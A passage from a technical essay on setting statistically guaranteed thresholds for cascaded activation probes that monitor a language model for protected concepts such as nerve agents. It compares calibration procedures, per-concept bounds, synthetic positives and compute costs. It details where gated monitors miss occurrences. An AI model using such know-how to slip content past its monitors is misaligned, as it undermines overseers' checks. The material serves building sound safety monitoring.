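The guarantee holds for any rule fixed in advance, so a poor rule wastes compute but doesn't push misses beyond the limit. If the rule raises a weak gate's threshold as fast as the others, that gate will determine nearly every T and hold the other thresholds down. A better rule puts the probes on a common scale. For example, each threshold could be the score below which a share t of some other nerve-agent positives falls, such as those left over from repairing the gates. An operator with no spare positives can use percentiles of ordinary traffic instead.

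Face detection researchers used earlier versions of this idea. *Robust Object Detection via Soft Cascade* (Bourdev and Brandt, 2005) replaced separate stages with one long sum of small classifiers and placed a rejection threshold after each term. A simple curve, defined by a few numbers, sets the share of faces the detector may lose at each point, and this determines all the thresholds.

*Multiple-Instance Pruning for Learning Efficient Cascade Detectors* (Zhang and Viola, 2007) works backwards from the final threshold. It sets each earlier threshold at the lowest running total among the faces that the complete classifier accepts, so the early thresholds don't lose any of those faces. Raising the final threshold shrinks this group, so the earlier thresholds rise or stay the same. The thresholds can also be higher because only one of the overlapping windows around a face has to survive. Counting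 a response as caught if any of its tokens is flagged allows higher thresholds in much the same way.

Zhang and Viola's method would suit a concept path. For each threshold on the nerve-agent probe, the operator sets each gate's threshold to that gate's lowest score among the positives the nerve-agent probe would flag. But both face-detection methods take their thresholds from labelled faces, so the same faces can't also provide the guarantee. The operator has to build the rule on one set of positives and compute T on another.

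### Tuning and reporting on the same positives

A reasonable alternative to the fixed rule is to set the thresholds from the top down, tuning each gate on the positives that survived the gate above, as Viola and Jones did with their validation faces. However, it is a mistake to then report path recall on the same positives as if it were an independent measurement.

Suppose an operator has 60 positives and raises each of the four thresholds on a path to the lowest score any positive gets on that probe. The path catches all 60, so its measured recall is 100%. But a different positive may have determined each threshold, and four free thresholds can fit the sample much more closely than one. If no occurrence scores low on more than one probe, there is about a 65% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5%. With the thresholds tied together, the path would still catch all 60, but that chance would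 be 4.6%.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, measured a similar problem with one threshold. They used language models to judge which of two summaries is better, and accepted a verdict only if the model's confidence exceeded the threshold. Their target was for accepted verdicts to agree with human annotators 90% of the time. For each of three models, they chose the lowest threshold that met the target on 500 calibration examples. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, these thresholds met the target on the test examples in 47.5–79.0% of runs, depending on the model.

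Jung and colleagues then ran the three models as a cascade and set its thresholds with a statistical test at δ = 10%. The cascade met the target in 90.8% of runs. It accepted verdicts on 55.7% of the examples, slightly less than the 57.7% for the untested GPT-4 threshold, which met the target least often. Their limit applies to errors among accepted verdicts, not to misses, but choosing a threshold without allowing for chance causes the same problem in both cases.

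The theory of tolerance regions gives a valid way to tune on survivors. The operator finds k from the one-gate rule and divides it among the probes, giving each a whole-number share of at least 1. With 500 positives and k = 17, the shares could be 4, 4, 4 and 5. The first threshold is the fourth lowest physical-world score. The operator removes the three positives below it, sets aside the one exactly on it, and repeats the process for the next probe with the remaining 496.

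This works because the remaining positives are a random sample of the occurrences that score above the first threshold, so the second step can treat them as a new sample. The positive on the threshold must be set aside because it determined where the threshold went. If no scores are tied, the path's miss rate has exactly the same distribution as that of a single gate set at rank 17. Ties can only reduce misses.

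The method needs at least 153 positives for α = δ = 5%, because k has to be at least 4. In the ten-example table, it would give thresholds of 0.16, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.12. These catch all ten positives, as t = 0.09 does, and three of the four are higher than 0.09. But the 95% confidence upper limit on the miss rate is 61% instead of 26%.

*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method for filters on a language model's responses. The system checks the filters in order, and the first one whose score is too high determines the action, such as a refusal. Each filter has a limit on the average loss from its interventions. On a concept path, a gate would incur a loss of 1 each time it rejected a true occurrence. Only the first gate to reject an occurrence would count, so the average losses would add up exactly to the path's miss rate. Four limits totalling 5% would therefore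 keep the average miss rate at or below 5%.

The simpler version of MultiRisk sets each threshold using the examples that passed the previous filters, without correction. Joshi and colleagues show that this version's risks can be arbitrarily large whatever limits the operator sets. The corrected version sets each threshold as if the earlier filters were slightly more lenient and let a few extra examples through. The size of the correction depends on upper and lower bounds on the cost. For a concept path, the lower bound should be 0, because an occurrence that passes a gate has a cost of 0. Setting it to 1 would remove the allowance for extra leniency.

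With 500 calibration examples and three filters, the two versions behaved almost identically, and both stayed within their limits on average. The correction therefore probably matters most with small samples, which are usual for rare concepts. Like conformal risk control, MultiRisk guarantees only that the limits hold on average, which isn't enough for a protected concept.

### Searching over combinations

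The best combination of thresholds may not lie on any path the operator would think of in advance. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, provide a general way to search for it. For a concept path, the steps are:

1. List N combinations of thresholds before looking at the calibration positives.
2. Count how many positives each combination misses.
3. Calculate a p-value for each combination, which here is the chance of seeing so few misses if its true miss rate were α.
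4. Keep every combination with a p-value of at most δ/N.
5. Use whichever of these needs the least compute.

Dividing δ by N is the Bonferroni correction again. It ensures that the chance of any kept combination having a true miss rate above α is at most δ. The operator can therefore choose among the kept combinations in any way, including by their results on the same data. The p-value for a count of misses is the binomial sum from the one-gate rule. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a formula for losses anywhere between 0 and 1, such as the share of a conversation's mentions that the path misses. Their method doesn't require the loss to fall as the thresholds fall, so it also covers losses that conformal risk control can't handle directly.

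The cost of searching grows slowly, because the minimum sample depends on the logarithm of N.

| Combinations searched | Fewest positives, α = δ = 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59 |
| 10 | 104 |
| 100 | 149 |
| 1,000 | 194 |
| 10,000 | 238 |

Ten values for each of the four thresholds give 10,000 combinations. Splitting the limits equally takes 349 positives, and searching all the combinations takes fewer.

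The first row describes an operator who tunes the thresholds by any method on one set of positives, freezes them and tests them once on another set. If the test has no misses, 59 fresh positives are enough. If it fails, the operator can't adjust the thresholds and retest on the same positives, because each retry adds another combination to the search.

Fixed-sequence testing can remove the need for a correction. The operator lists the combinations in advance, usually from the most lenient to the strictest, and tests each at the full δ until one fails. The operator can then use any combination that passed. If the thresholds rise together along the list, the last combination to pass is the kth lowest T, so the one-setting procedure is a special case.

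An operator who can't decide how fast each gate should rise can prepare five different rules, test each at δ/5 and keep the result that needs the least computation. This takes at least 90 positives, compared with 59 for one rule. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a similar test that starts from several points in one sequence, and a more general one that reallocates a passing combination's share of δ to its neighbours.

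Pareto testing, which Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses data to narrow the search. A combination is on the Pareto frontier if no other combination does better on one objective without doing worse on another. For a cascade, the objectives would be few misses and little compute. The operator could use one set of positives to find the frontier and order the combinations on it, then run a fixed-sequence test on a second set. Joshi and colleagues note that this doesn't help in their problem, where every combination is on the frontier. It should be more useful on a concept path, because when a gate separates nerve agents poorly from other text, many combinations miss more positives and use more compute than necessary.

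*Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) reduces the correction by using the order of the stages. Its systems first retrieve documents for a query and then rank them, with a separate limit on the loss at each stage. Suppose each stage has 100 possible settings. The method tests each first-stage setting at δ/100 instead of correcting for all 10,000 pairs. For each one that passes, it tests the second-stage settings in a fixed sequence, again at δ/100.

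The same approach would work on a concept path. The operator could try 1,000 combinations of thresholds for the three gates and, for each, raise the leaf probe's threshold in a fixed sequence. This requires at least 194 positives instead of 238. The operator doesn't need a separate limit on misses at the gates, because the limit on the path already includes them.

Xu and colleagues also offer a conformal version, but its guarantee covers only the average loss. For the second stage, even that guarantee holds only as the sample grows very large, because the first stage's setting depends on the same calibration data, a form of the problem with tuning on survivors. To get a guarantee at a finite sample size, they have to split the data.

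### A cascade certified stage by stage

*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, CompCRC, for cascades in which a small language model answers a question if it is confident enough and otherwise passes it to a larger one. CompCRC limits the share of all questions for which some stage accepts a wrong answer. In a probe cascade, the error to limit is a different one, in which a gate rejects an occurrence of the concept and the occurrence is lost instead of moving to the next stage.

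In CompCRC, at most one stage accepts each answer, so the stages' errors add up to the total error, just as the losses at each gate add up to the path's miss rate. CompCRC uses one set of data to split the overall error limit between stages and choose candidate thresholds, and a second set to select among the candidates. It then freezes the thresholds and checks each stage on separate data. A stage that makes m errors on n questions passes if (m + 1)/(n + 1) is within its share of the limit. If any stage fails, the system switches to a fallback.

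Sun and colleagues tested a cascade of three models with 3, 9 and 14 billion parameters on exam questions (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and sentence completion (HellaSwag). Their main results use α = 0.45, which allows nearly half the answers to be wrong. The table compares the cascade with its middle model alone and gives costs relative to a simple routing method.

| Test | Wrong answers accepted, cascade | Accuracy, cascade | Cost, cascade | Accuracy, middle model | Cost, middle model |
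|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 16.7% | 83.3% | 1.29 | 85.0% | 1.10 |
| GSM8K | 23.7% | 75.3% | 1.11 | 86.7% | 1.05 |
| HellaSwag | 35.0% | 65.0% | 1.11 | 69.3% | 1.07 |

The middle model was more accurate than this cascade and used less compute on all three tests, so there would be little reason to use the cascade. Stricter limits were also hard to certify. The lowest limits at which the cascade passed were 0.35, 0.30 and 0.40.

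Splitting an error limit among stages can fail a cascade that a single test of the total would pass. On GSM8K at α = 0.25, the stages' corrected error rates added up to 0.18, but the cascade failed because the last stage's rate was 0.0312, above its share of 0.0307. The separate checks do show the operator which stage to repair, but a table of losses by gate could show the same thing without requiring every gate to pass before the cascade can be used.

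The guarantee also averages over all outcomes of certification, and Sun and colleagues count a failed certification as zero accepted errors. A cascade that passes can therefore have an error rate above α without contradicting the theorem. For a protected concept, it would be better to freeze the thresholds and apply the binomial test to misses along the whole path.

### Which procedure to use

With 500 positives and α = δ = 5%, the procedures allow very different numbers of misses in the calibration sample. A procedure that allows more misses can set higher thresholds, so less traffic passes through the gates.

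| Procedure | Fewest positives | Misses allowed among 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split between four thresholds | 349 | 0 |
| One setting for the whole path | 59 | 16 |
| Five rules for the thresholds, cheapest result kept | 90 | 13 |
| Top-down, with positives set aside | 153 | 13 to 16 |
| Search over 100 combinations | 149 | 10 |
| Search over 10,000 combinations | 238 | 6 |

One setting for the whole path is the best default because it needs the fewest positives, works with any rule for combining tokens, and allows the most misses. However, the safe combination of thresholds that uses the least compute may be far from the rule the operator fixed. A search could then find thresholds that use less compute, even though it allows only ten misses. Preparing several rules is a good first response to that risk, and lowers the number of allowed misses by only a few.

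A full search makes sense when positives are plentiful and the operator has little idea how the gates trade misses against compute. The top-down method is preferable when the operator wants to decide how many misses to allow at each gate but has no spare positives for building a rule. Splitting the limits makes sense mainly when different teams maintain the gates or replace them at different times, because recalibrating the whole path after every change would be impractical.

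## Protecting many rare concepts with few examples of each

The procedures so far protect one concept at a time. An operator might list 50 concepts, many of them behind the same gates and some with only a few known positives. A longer list increases both the compute used below shared gates and the number of positives each concept needs. Most methods that need fewer positives weaken the bound.

### Gates that several concepts share

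Suppose explosives, nerve agents, radioactive materials and food tampering all sit under the substances gate. Calibrating each concept's path on its own positives gives four different thresholds for that gate. The gate has to run at the lowest of the four. Every concept's bound still holds there, because lowering a threshold never blocks an occurrence that a higher one would let through. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026) likewise proves that, for classifiers that return lists of candidate labels, the most lenient threshold any target needs meets all the targets.

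In this invented example, 30% of all traffic reaches the substances gate.

| Protected concept | Threshold it needs | Pass rate at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 0.46 | 8% |
| Nerve agents | 0.42 | 9% |
| Radioactive materials | 0.40 | 10% |
| Food tampering | 0.07 | 27% |

Without food tampering, the gate could run at a threshold of 0.40 and pass 10% of traffic. Because that one concept is badly separated, the gate instead passes 27% of traffic and stops only a tenth of the responses that reach it. In a hierarchy shaped like *sumo-wordnet-v4*, about 19 probes sit directly beneath a gate at this level, so including food tampering raises the average number of them that run per response from 1.9 to 5.1.

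The operator can instead move the food-tampering probe to the always-run list, which adds one probe per response, and return the gate to 0.40. The operator can decide this after seeing the thresholds because the gate's threshold is still at or below the one each remaining concept needs. The food-tampering probe can keep its own threshold, since running it on more traffic can't add misses.

### Many bounds at once

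If each of 50 concepts has a bound with δ = 5%, up to 2.5 of those bounds fail on average. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails can reach 92%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that all 50 bounds hold can apply the Bonferroni correction and give each concept δ = 5%/50 = 0.1%. With α = 5%, the one-gate formula then requires at least 135 positives for each concept.

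| Protected concepts | Fewest positives for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 |
| 10 | 104 | 1,040 |
| 50 | 135 | 6,750 |
| 500 | 180 | 90,000 |

The correction itself is modest. Most of the total comes from having to label positives for every concept separately.

The shares of δ don't have to be equal, as long as the operator sets them from the sample sizes and not from the scores. Suppose 45 of the 50 concepts have 300 positives each. Giving each of those 45 a δ of 0.01% uses 0.45% in total and leaves 0.91% for each of the other five. Those five then need 92 positives each instead of 135. The thresholds for the 45 concepts become slightly lower, because each concept may now miss only two of its 300 calibration positives instead of four.

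Using one setting for the whole branch, as for a single path, avoids the correction. A rule fixed in advance converts this setting into every threshold in the branch, including those of the leaf probes. The operator calculates the highest setting that each concept's positives allow, then runs the branch at the lowest of these. The operator doesn't know which concept has the lowest true limit, but any setting that is safe for that concept is safe for all the others. The chosen setting can be unsafe for that concept only if its own calibration sample gave too high a limit, which has a chance of at most δ. So 59 positives per concept are enough, whether the branch has 50 concepts or 500.

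However, the worst concept now lowers every leaf threshold as well as the gates, which causes more false alarms across the branch. The operator would also need to go back to the correction to drop the worst concept after seeing the results.

### Bounds on an average

A bound for every concept is much stronger than a bound on their average, and there are two common averages. One counts all occurrences equally, so frequent concepts dominate. The other, the macro-average, counts all concepts equally. For 50 concepts and a 5% limit on misses, the three bounds permit very different failures:

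| The 5% limit applies to | Worst case it permits |
|---|---|
| All occurrences together | Zero recall on any concepts that make up 5% of occurrences |
| The macro-average | Zero recall on two concepts and 50% on a third |
| Every concept | 95% recall on each |

Recall measured over a family of concepts can hide failures on a single concept, just as a gate's average recall can. A gate can have 95% recall over a family of weapons concepts and still miss every nerve-agent example if those make up 5% of the family's examples.

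Research on classifiers that return lists of labels shows that real systems fail unevenly across classes. Coverage is the share of cases in which the list includes the right label, so coverage of one class corresponds to recall for one concept, and longer lists correspond to a higher pass rate. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) used 50,000 images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, to calibrate a classifier for 90% coverage overall. Overall coverage was 89.8%, but it was 99.2% for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs.

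Coverage varies even more between classes when some are rare. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) used photographs of 1,081 plant species, some with thousands of images and others with a handful. At 90% coverage overall, 421 species had coverage below 50%.

### Pooling related concepts

The simplest way to manage with few examples is to pool them across related concepts. Ten concepts with six positives each make a pool of 60, enough for a 5% limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence. But this limit applies to the family as a whole, with each concept weighted by its share of the pool. If each concept makes up a tenth of the pool, one could have a 50% miss rate while the family's is 5%. If a red team filled the pool mostly with easy concepts, the limit is even less informative about the hard ones.

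Tightening the family's limit would protect each concept, but pooling would then no longer reduce the number of positives needed. A 5% limit for a concept that makes up a tenth of the family requires a 0.5% limit for the family, which takes 598 pooled positives. Limiting each of ten concepts separately, with one setting shared by all, takes 59 positives per concept, or 590 in total.

Pooling rare concepts saves labels only if their scores are distributed alike, and sharing a parent in the taxonomy doesn't guarantee this. The thesis *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) concludes that grouping classes by their score distributions is better for conformal prediction than grouping them by a given hierarchy, although the hierarchy gives more insight into the underlying process.

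### Clustering by score distribution

Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues group classes by their scores:

1. Split the labelled examples at random into a clustering part and a calibration part.
2. Summarise each class's scores in the clustering part by a few percentiles.
3. Group classes with similar percentiles, using a standard clustering algorithm (k-means).
4. Set one threshold per cluster from the pooled examples in the calibration part.

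For a gate, the operator would compare low percentiles, because misses come from the lowest scores.

The method guarantees coverage of 1 − α for each cluster as a whole, but only 1 − α − ε for each class in it, where ε is the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of any two classes in the cluster. With α = 5% and ε = 5%, a concept's miss rate, averaged over calibration samples, could reach 10%.

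The value of ε is unknown, and a small sample can't show that it is small. The cumulative distribution of 60 sampled scores can differ from the true one by 17 percentage points at some score by chance alone. So a guarantee that depends on ε is closer to a reasonable expectation than to a bound.

On ImageNet, clustering was a good compromise. The table gives the average distance between a class's coverage and the 90% target, in percentage points, followed by the average number of labels per list.

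| Examples per class | One pooled threshold | A threshold per class | A threshold per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2; 1.9 labels | 7.7; 354.4 labels | 4.9; 2.5 labels |
| 20 | 5.2; 1.9 labels | 5.4; 23.0 labels | 3.9; 2.7 labels |
| 50 | 5.3; 1.9 labels | 3.4; 5.1 labels | 3.1; 2.6 labels |
| 75 | 5.2; 1.9 labels | 2.8; 4.2 labels | 2.8; 2.7 labels |

The distance counts coverage above the target as heavily as coverage below it, so it doesn't measure misses. With ten examples, many of the separate thresholds are so lenient that the lists grow to a third of all classes. Lists that long are useless to a reader, but for a gate, including too many classes is the safe way to err.

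Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each class if even the rarest has about 100 examples, a shared threshold for each cluster of classes if there are around 20 to 75 examples per class, and a single pooled threshold if there are fewer than ten. Their method also puts any class with too few examples to cluster (fewer than 19 in the data used for clustering, for α = 5%) in a "null" group, which uses the pooled threshold. Pooling the rarest classes is sensible for plant photographs but backwards for protected concepts, because the concepts with the least evidence get the threshold that fits the average concept.

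### Giving rare concepts more weight

Ding, Fermanian and Salmon's main method divides the classifier's probability for each species by that species' prevalence, so a rare species can make the list with a lower probability. They don't try to guarantee coverage for each species. At 90% overall coverage, the method cut the number of species below 50% coverage from 421 to 180 and increased the average list from 1.57 to 2.57 species. Using a separate threshold for each species left none below 50% coverage, but the average list had 780 species.

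A weighted version favours species the user picks. Applying it to 33 at-risk species improved coverage of those species, lengthened the lists slightly and had no discernible effect on other species. Another method mixes each species' own threshold with the pooled one. A mix of 99% own and 1% pooled reduced the average list from 780 species to 7.6. In the worst case, mixing doubles the permitted miss rate over all species together, but coverage in tests stayed close to the target.

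These methods help with the average rare class but guarantee only overall coverage. An operator could use them to decide how to allocate compute among concepts that don't need a bound.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues do guarantee the macro-average, by weighting examples so that each class counts equally however many examples it has. For a gate, the operator would choose the highest threshold for which

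average of the concepts' miss rates + 1/(K × n_min) ≤ α

where K is the number of concepts and n_min is the number of positives for the concept that has the fewest. With 50 concepts and ten positives each, the added term is only 0.2 percentage points, so the gate may miss 24 of the 500 positives. Those 24 could include all ten positives for each of two concepts.

A concept with no positives counts as completely missed. Each such concept uses up two percentage points of the 5% limit, so three of them force the gate to stay open. The operator can change the weights after counting the positives, and giving these concepts a weight of zero solves the problem by dropping them from the guarantee. Readers therefore need to know which concepts had a weight of zero to judge such a guarantee.

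On a 330-species version of the plant data, a 95% target for the macro-average gave lists averaging 9.2 species, or 4.4 with the prevalence adjustment, compared with 263.4 for separate thresholds. The guarantee holds only on average over concepts and calibration samples, so it doesn't ensure that each protected concept meets the target, or that the target is met with the particular calibration sample used.

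### Synthetic positives

A language model can write hundreds of occurrences of a rare concept in minutes. They will often be clearer and more typical than real ones, because the prompt names the concept. If they score higher than real occurrences, a threshold set on them will be too high, and generating more won't fix this. The binomial sum would give a tight limit on the miss rate, but only for synthetic text.

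Reweighting is meant to correct for this by giving more weight to synthetic positives of kinds that are common among real ones. Choosing the weights requires real positives to estimate how the synthetic and real distributions differ. Reweighting also can't help with kinds of occurrence that the language model never produced.

*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the real examples as a check. The experiments covered 30 ImageNet classes, with 15 real and 1,000 generated images per class and a coverage target of 95%. Fifteen examples are too few for the conformal rule at 95%, so calibrating on real images alone produced lists containing every possible label. Calibrating on generated images alone fell short of the target for some classes.

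Their method calculates a threshold from the synthetic scores but only accepts it within a range set by the real scores. For a gate, the rule would be to use the lower of the synthetic threshold and a chosen low-ranking real score. With 15 real positives and the lowest real score as the chosen one, the miss rate is at most 1/16, or 6.25%, on average over calibration samples, however poor the synthetic positives are. This bound wouldn't hold if the operator mixed the real and synthetic scores.

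The worst-case guarantee therefore comes only from the 15 real positives. At 95% confidence, the lowest miss-rate limit they can support is 18%. Good synthetic positives can bring the actual miss rate closer to the target, but the operator can't show that they have. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) extends the approach to other losses, including the share of positives missed, and gives an example with a 5% target and a guaranteed limit of 10%.

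Real examples of other concepts can replace generated ones. Bashari and colleagues drew 1,500 images from 100 other classes and kept the 300 whose scores were most similar to those of the class in question. This brought coverage closer to the target than using all 1,500. For nerve agents, the equivalent would be to borrow positives from the other concepts with the most similar scores, subject to the same ceiling from the real nerve-agent scores.

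### Hazard screening on unseen families

Hasan (2026), in *CRC-Screen*, tested what happens when a concept has no calibration positives at all. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences, usually by comparing them with lists of known hazards. Hasan took 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins from UniProt, a public protein database, and gave each a score that combined three signals:

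- similarity of its sequence to known toxins
- the verdict of five language models that read its database entry
- similarity of that entry's text to the entries for known toxins.

Hasan then held out one of ten biological families at a time, such as pit vipers or wolf spiders, fitted the combined score on some of the remaining toxins, and used others to set the threshold by conformal risk control, with α = 5%. Each threshold was based on 51 to 58 toxins, and each held-out family contained 5 to 29.

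The screen caught all 138 toxins across the ten tests and wrongly flagged one of 276 harmless proteins. But the guarantee didn't cover these tests, because it assumes that calibration and test examples are exchangeable, and holding out a family deliberately breaks that assumption. Hasan therefore adds a term of 19 to 44 percentage points for the distance between the calibration and test scores. The resulting limit on the expected miss rate is 24–49%, depending on the family.

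Even that limit is approximate. Hasan measured the distance with a histogram and notes that the result is a proxy for the theoretical distance, not an upper bound on it. The histogram had 50 bins and the smallest test had only 15 proteins, so some of the measured distance is probably due to chance.

The perfect record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Catching five toxins out of five is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate as high as 45% for that family. If the ten families were a random sample of all families, up to 26% of other families could still have misses in a similar test. The language models' instructions named some toxins as examples, including ricin, so the held-out families may not have been entirely new to the models.

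When a score separates a concept poorly, a threshold that limits misses can cause many false alarms. Sequence similarity alone barely distinguished toxins in an unseen family from harmless proteins, so meeting the limit on misses meant flagging every harmless protein in all ten tests.

Hasan concludes that a shortage of calibration data, not the algorithm, limits certified screening. With about 55 toxins, even the average guarantee cannot have a limit below 1.77%, and a 0.1% limit would need about 18 times as many toxins.

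Operators of probe cascades could copy the design of the test by holding out each concept in a family in turn and setting the gate thresholds using the others. This shows how often the gates would have missed a concept that nobody had calibrated them for.

### Certifying groups separately

*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) gives evidence on the drawbacks of using separate bounds. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, extracted 13,859 fields, such as prices, from 800 receipts, and only 49% of the values were correct. The system accepts a value if its confidence score is high enough and otherwise sends it to a person. The aim was to keep errors among accepted values below 10%, with 90% confidence. This limits false acceptances rather than misses, but the statistics are the same.

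Gurram divided the fields into three groups by how clearly each value could be traced to a place on the receipt, then used an exact binomial test to set a threshold for each group, correcting for the 15 thresholds tried.

| Procedure | Share of values accepted | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled threshold | 9.1% | 5.7% |
| A threshold per group | 17.1% | 6.8% |
| A threshold per group, corrected for fields that share a receipt | 14.0% | 5.1% |
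| A threshold per group, counting receipts instead of fields | 6.0% | 2.0% |

In the second row, each group has its own 10% chance of failure. Dividing that 10% among the three groups, so that all three limits hold together, reduced the share accepted only from 17.1% to 16.0%. Correcting for several limits also has a small effect in the sample-size formula.

Correcting for shared receipts had a larger effect. Fields from one receipt tend to be right or wrong together, so the sample contained only about half as much information as its size suggested. In the last row, which makes the most realistic assumption, the procedure accepted nothing in 19 of 40 random splits. The 2.0% error rate counts those splits as having zero error. Calibration positives from shared conversations lose information in the same way. If the loss is also about half, 135 positives carry about as much information as 68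 independent ones.

Separate thresholds didn't always accept more values. On a set of scanned forms, where 68% of the values were correct, a pooled threshold accepted 28.0% and separate ones 14.9%. With two weaker language models on the receipts, every procedure with a stated confidence level accepted at most 0.5% of values. Gurram argues that separating groups helps where the score misses a real difference between them, and otherwise only leaves less data for each threshold. An operator with protected concepts has less choice, because a pooled threshold doesn't give the bound they need, even if it saves more compute.

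### What to do with 0, 10, 60 or 300 positives

The operator should count independent positives, one per conversation or other source, before looking at any scores. For each count, the table shows the lowest limit on the miss rate that can be supported, with the threshold set at the lowest-scoring positive. The last column applies when the concept is one of 50, each with its own threshold and an equal share of δ.

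| Positives | Limit at 95% confidence | Limit as one of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 10 | 26% | 50% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 10.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.3% |

**With 0 positives,** no method gives a bound. The leaf probe goes on the always-run list. The operator can set its threshold based on how many alarms reviewers can handle, and use synthetic positives as a rough check that the probe fires at all. The operator should list the concept as monitored but not bounded.

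**With 10 positives,** the leaf probe still belongs on the always-run list. A 26% limit is rarely worth having, and the ten examples may well be more useful for training the probe. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon note that training usually takes most examples of rare classes anyway. If the operator keeps the ten for calibration, they can be used to cap a threshold set from synthetic or borrowed positives.

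A concept with 60 positives can have its own 5% bound and go behind gates, provided the threshold its path needs at each shared gate doesn't raise the pass rate too much. If it is one of 50 concepts whose bounds must all hold together, it needs 135 positives. With only 60, the operator can tie the branch to one setting, report the looser 10.9% limit, or keep δ = 5% for each concept and accept that two or three of the 50 bounds may be wrong. Pooling the 60 positives with those of other concepts would give up a bound the concept can support alone.

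A concept with 300 positives should always have its own threshold. A 5% limit then allows eight misses among the calibration positives, or four if the concept is one of 50 being protected, so a few strange examples no longer determine the gate's pass rate. The operator can also choose a 1% limit, but only by setting the threshold at the lowest score among those positives again.

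## Dividing a compute budget between gates and probes

Lowering a gate's threshold to miss fewer instances of a rare concept sends more inputs to the probes below it. An operator therefore needs to know how much compute each threshold requires, and whether the same compute would prevent more misses elsewhere in the cascade.

### Expected cost per token

The expected compute for one token is a sum over all the probes in the cascade:

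expected cost = c₁π₁ + c₂π₂ + … + cₘπₘ

Here cⱼ is the compute that probe j uses on one token, and πⱼ is the chance that the gates above it are open. For the top probes and the always-run list, πⱼ is 1. For a probe with one parent, πⱼ is the parent's pass rate, and for a probe with several parents, it is the share of traffic on which at least one of them is open. The formula holds however the gates' errors overlap, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

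Each π has two parts. Let p be the prevalence of a protected concept, r the share of its occurrences that open the gates, and f the share of all other traffic that opens them:

π = p × r + (1 − p) × f

Suppose the concept occurs once in 10,000 tokens, r is 95% and f is 2%. The concept then contributes about 0.01 percentage points to the pass rate, and everything else contributes 2. Raising r to 100% without changing f would add only one run of each probe per 200,000 tokens. Almost all the extra compute from lowering the threshold therefore comes from the unrelated tokens it also lets through.

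The operator can therefore estimate compute use from unlabelled traffic, without collecting positives. On 10,000 random responses, a pass rate of 2% has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, which is accurate enough for planning. A test set with many positives would make the estimate far too high. If half its examples contained the concept, the same gates would open on 48.5% of them.

The gate should also pass some of the unrelated traffic. A substances gate, for example, should open on recipes and questions about medicines, so better training can't reduce its pass rate far below the share of traffic that concerns substances.

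### Whether to gate at all

Gating only makes sense if running every probe on every token (flat evaluation) would take too much compute. Counting multiply-adds (one multiplication followed by one addition) gives a rough estimate of that compute.

HatCat's networks have hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The card for the Gemma pack doesn't give the input width, but 7,947 networks that take up 5.1 GB at two bytes per weight must have between about 2,440 and 2,630 inputs each, depending on the definition of a gigabyte. Gemma 3 4B's activations have 2,560 numbers per token, which fits. Each network then needs

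2,560 × 128 + 128 × 64 + 64 = 335,936 multiply-adds

and all 7,947 need 2.67 billion. A linear probe needs only 2,560, so the same number of linear probes would need 20.3 million. The model's own forward pass, which takes one token through all its layers, uses roughly one multiply-add per parameter, or about 4 billion for Gemma 3 4B. The table also shows a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations have 8,192 numbers.

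| All 7,947 probes on every token | Gemma 3 4B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Networks like HatCat's | 2.67 billion (67% of the forward pass) | 8.40 billion (12%) |
| Linear probes | 20.3 million (0.5%) | 65.1 million (0.09%) |

HatCat's *The little model under the hat* advertises monitoring that is "Always on, minimal overhead". Running the whole pack flat on Gemma would not be minimal overhead, since it would add two-thirds to the model's compute. The strict cascade described at the start, with about 39 networks per token, would need 13 million multiply-adds, or 0.3% of the forward pass.

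But flat linear probes need only 0.5%, and they have no gates to cause misses. For a hierarchy of this size, an operator should probably try them first. They may be less accurate than the networks, although a network with 336,000 weights is unlikely to learn anything complicated from 100 training examples. McKenzie and colleagues found that their simplest probe, which averages over tokens, did best when training data was scarce.

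As a compromise, all the networks that read the same activations could share one first layer, since that layer accounts for 97.5% of each network's multiply-adds. The full set would then need about 66 million multiply-adds, or 1.6% of Gemma's forward pass. However, the operator would have to retrain the networks together, and 128 shared units might not carry enough information for thousands of concepts.

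Counting multiply-adds also somewhat overstates the savings from gating. A GPU can evaluate thousands of linear probes as one matrix multiplication, whereas a cascade must compute each level's scores before selecting the next probes, and different tokens need different probes. Gating linear probes could easily take more time than it saves. Gating is more useful when the stage below the gate needs a lot of compute, such as a large set of networks on a small model or a call to another language model.

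### The allocation rule

If gating is worthwhile, the operator has to decide how much recall each gate may give up. Suppose one gate on a path could save 10 probe runs per token by giving up another 1% of recall, and a second gate could recover 1% with only 2 extra runs per token. Tightening the first and loosening the second leaves path recall unchanged and saves 8 runs per token. The operator can keep making such exchanges until both gates save the same number of runs per 1% of recall given up.

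Because recalls multiply along a path, the natural unit for these exchanges is the logarithm of recall, which adds up:

log(path recall) = log r₁ + log r₂ + … + log rₖ

Each rᵢ is the recall on occurrences that reach probe i. A fall of 0.01 in log recall is a loss of about 1% of those occurrences, at any point on the path. To minimise the expected cost C while keeping path recall at 1 − α, the operator needs

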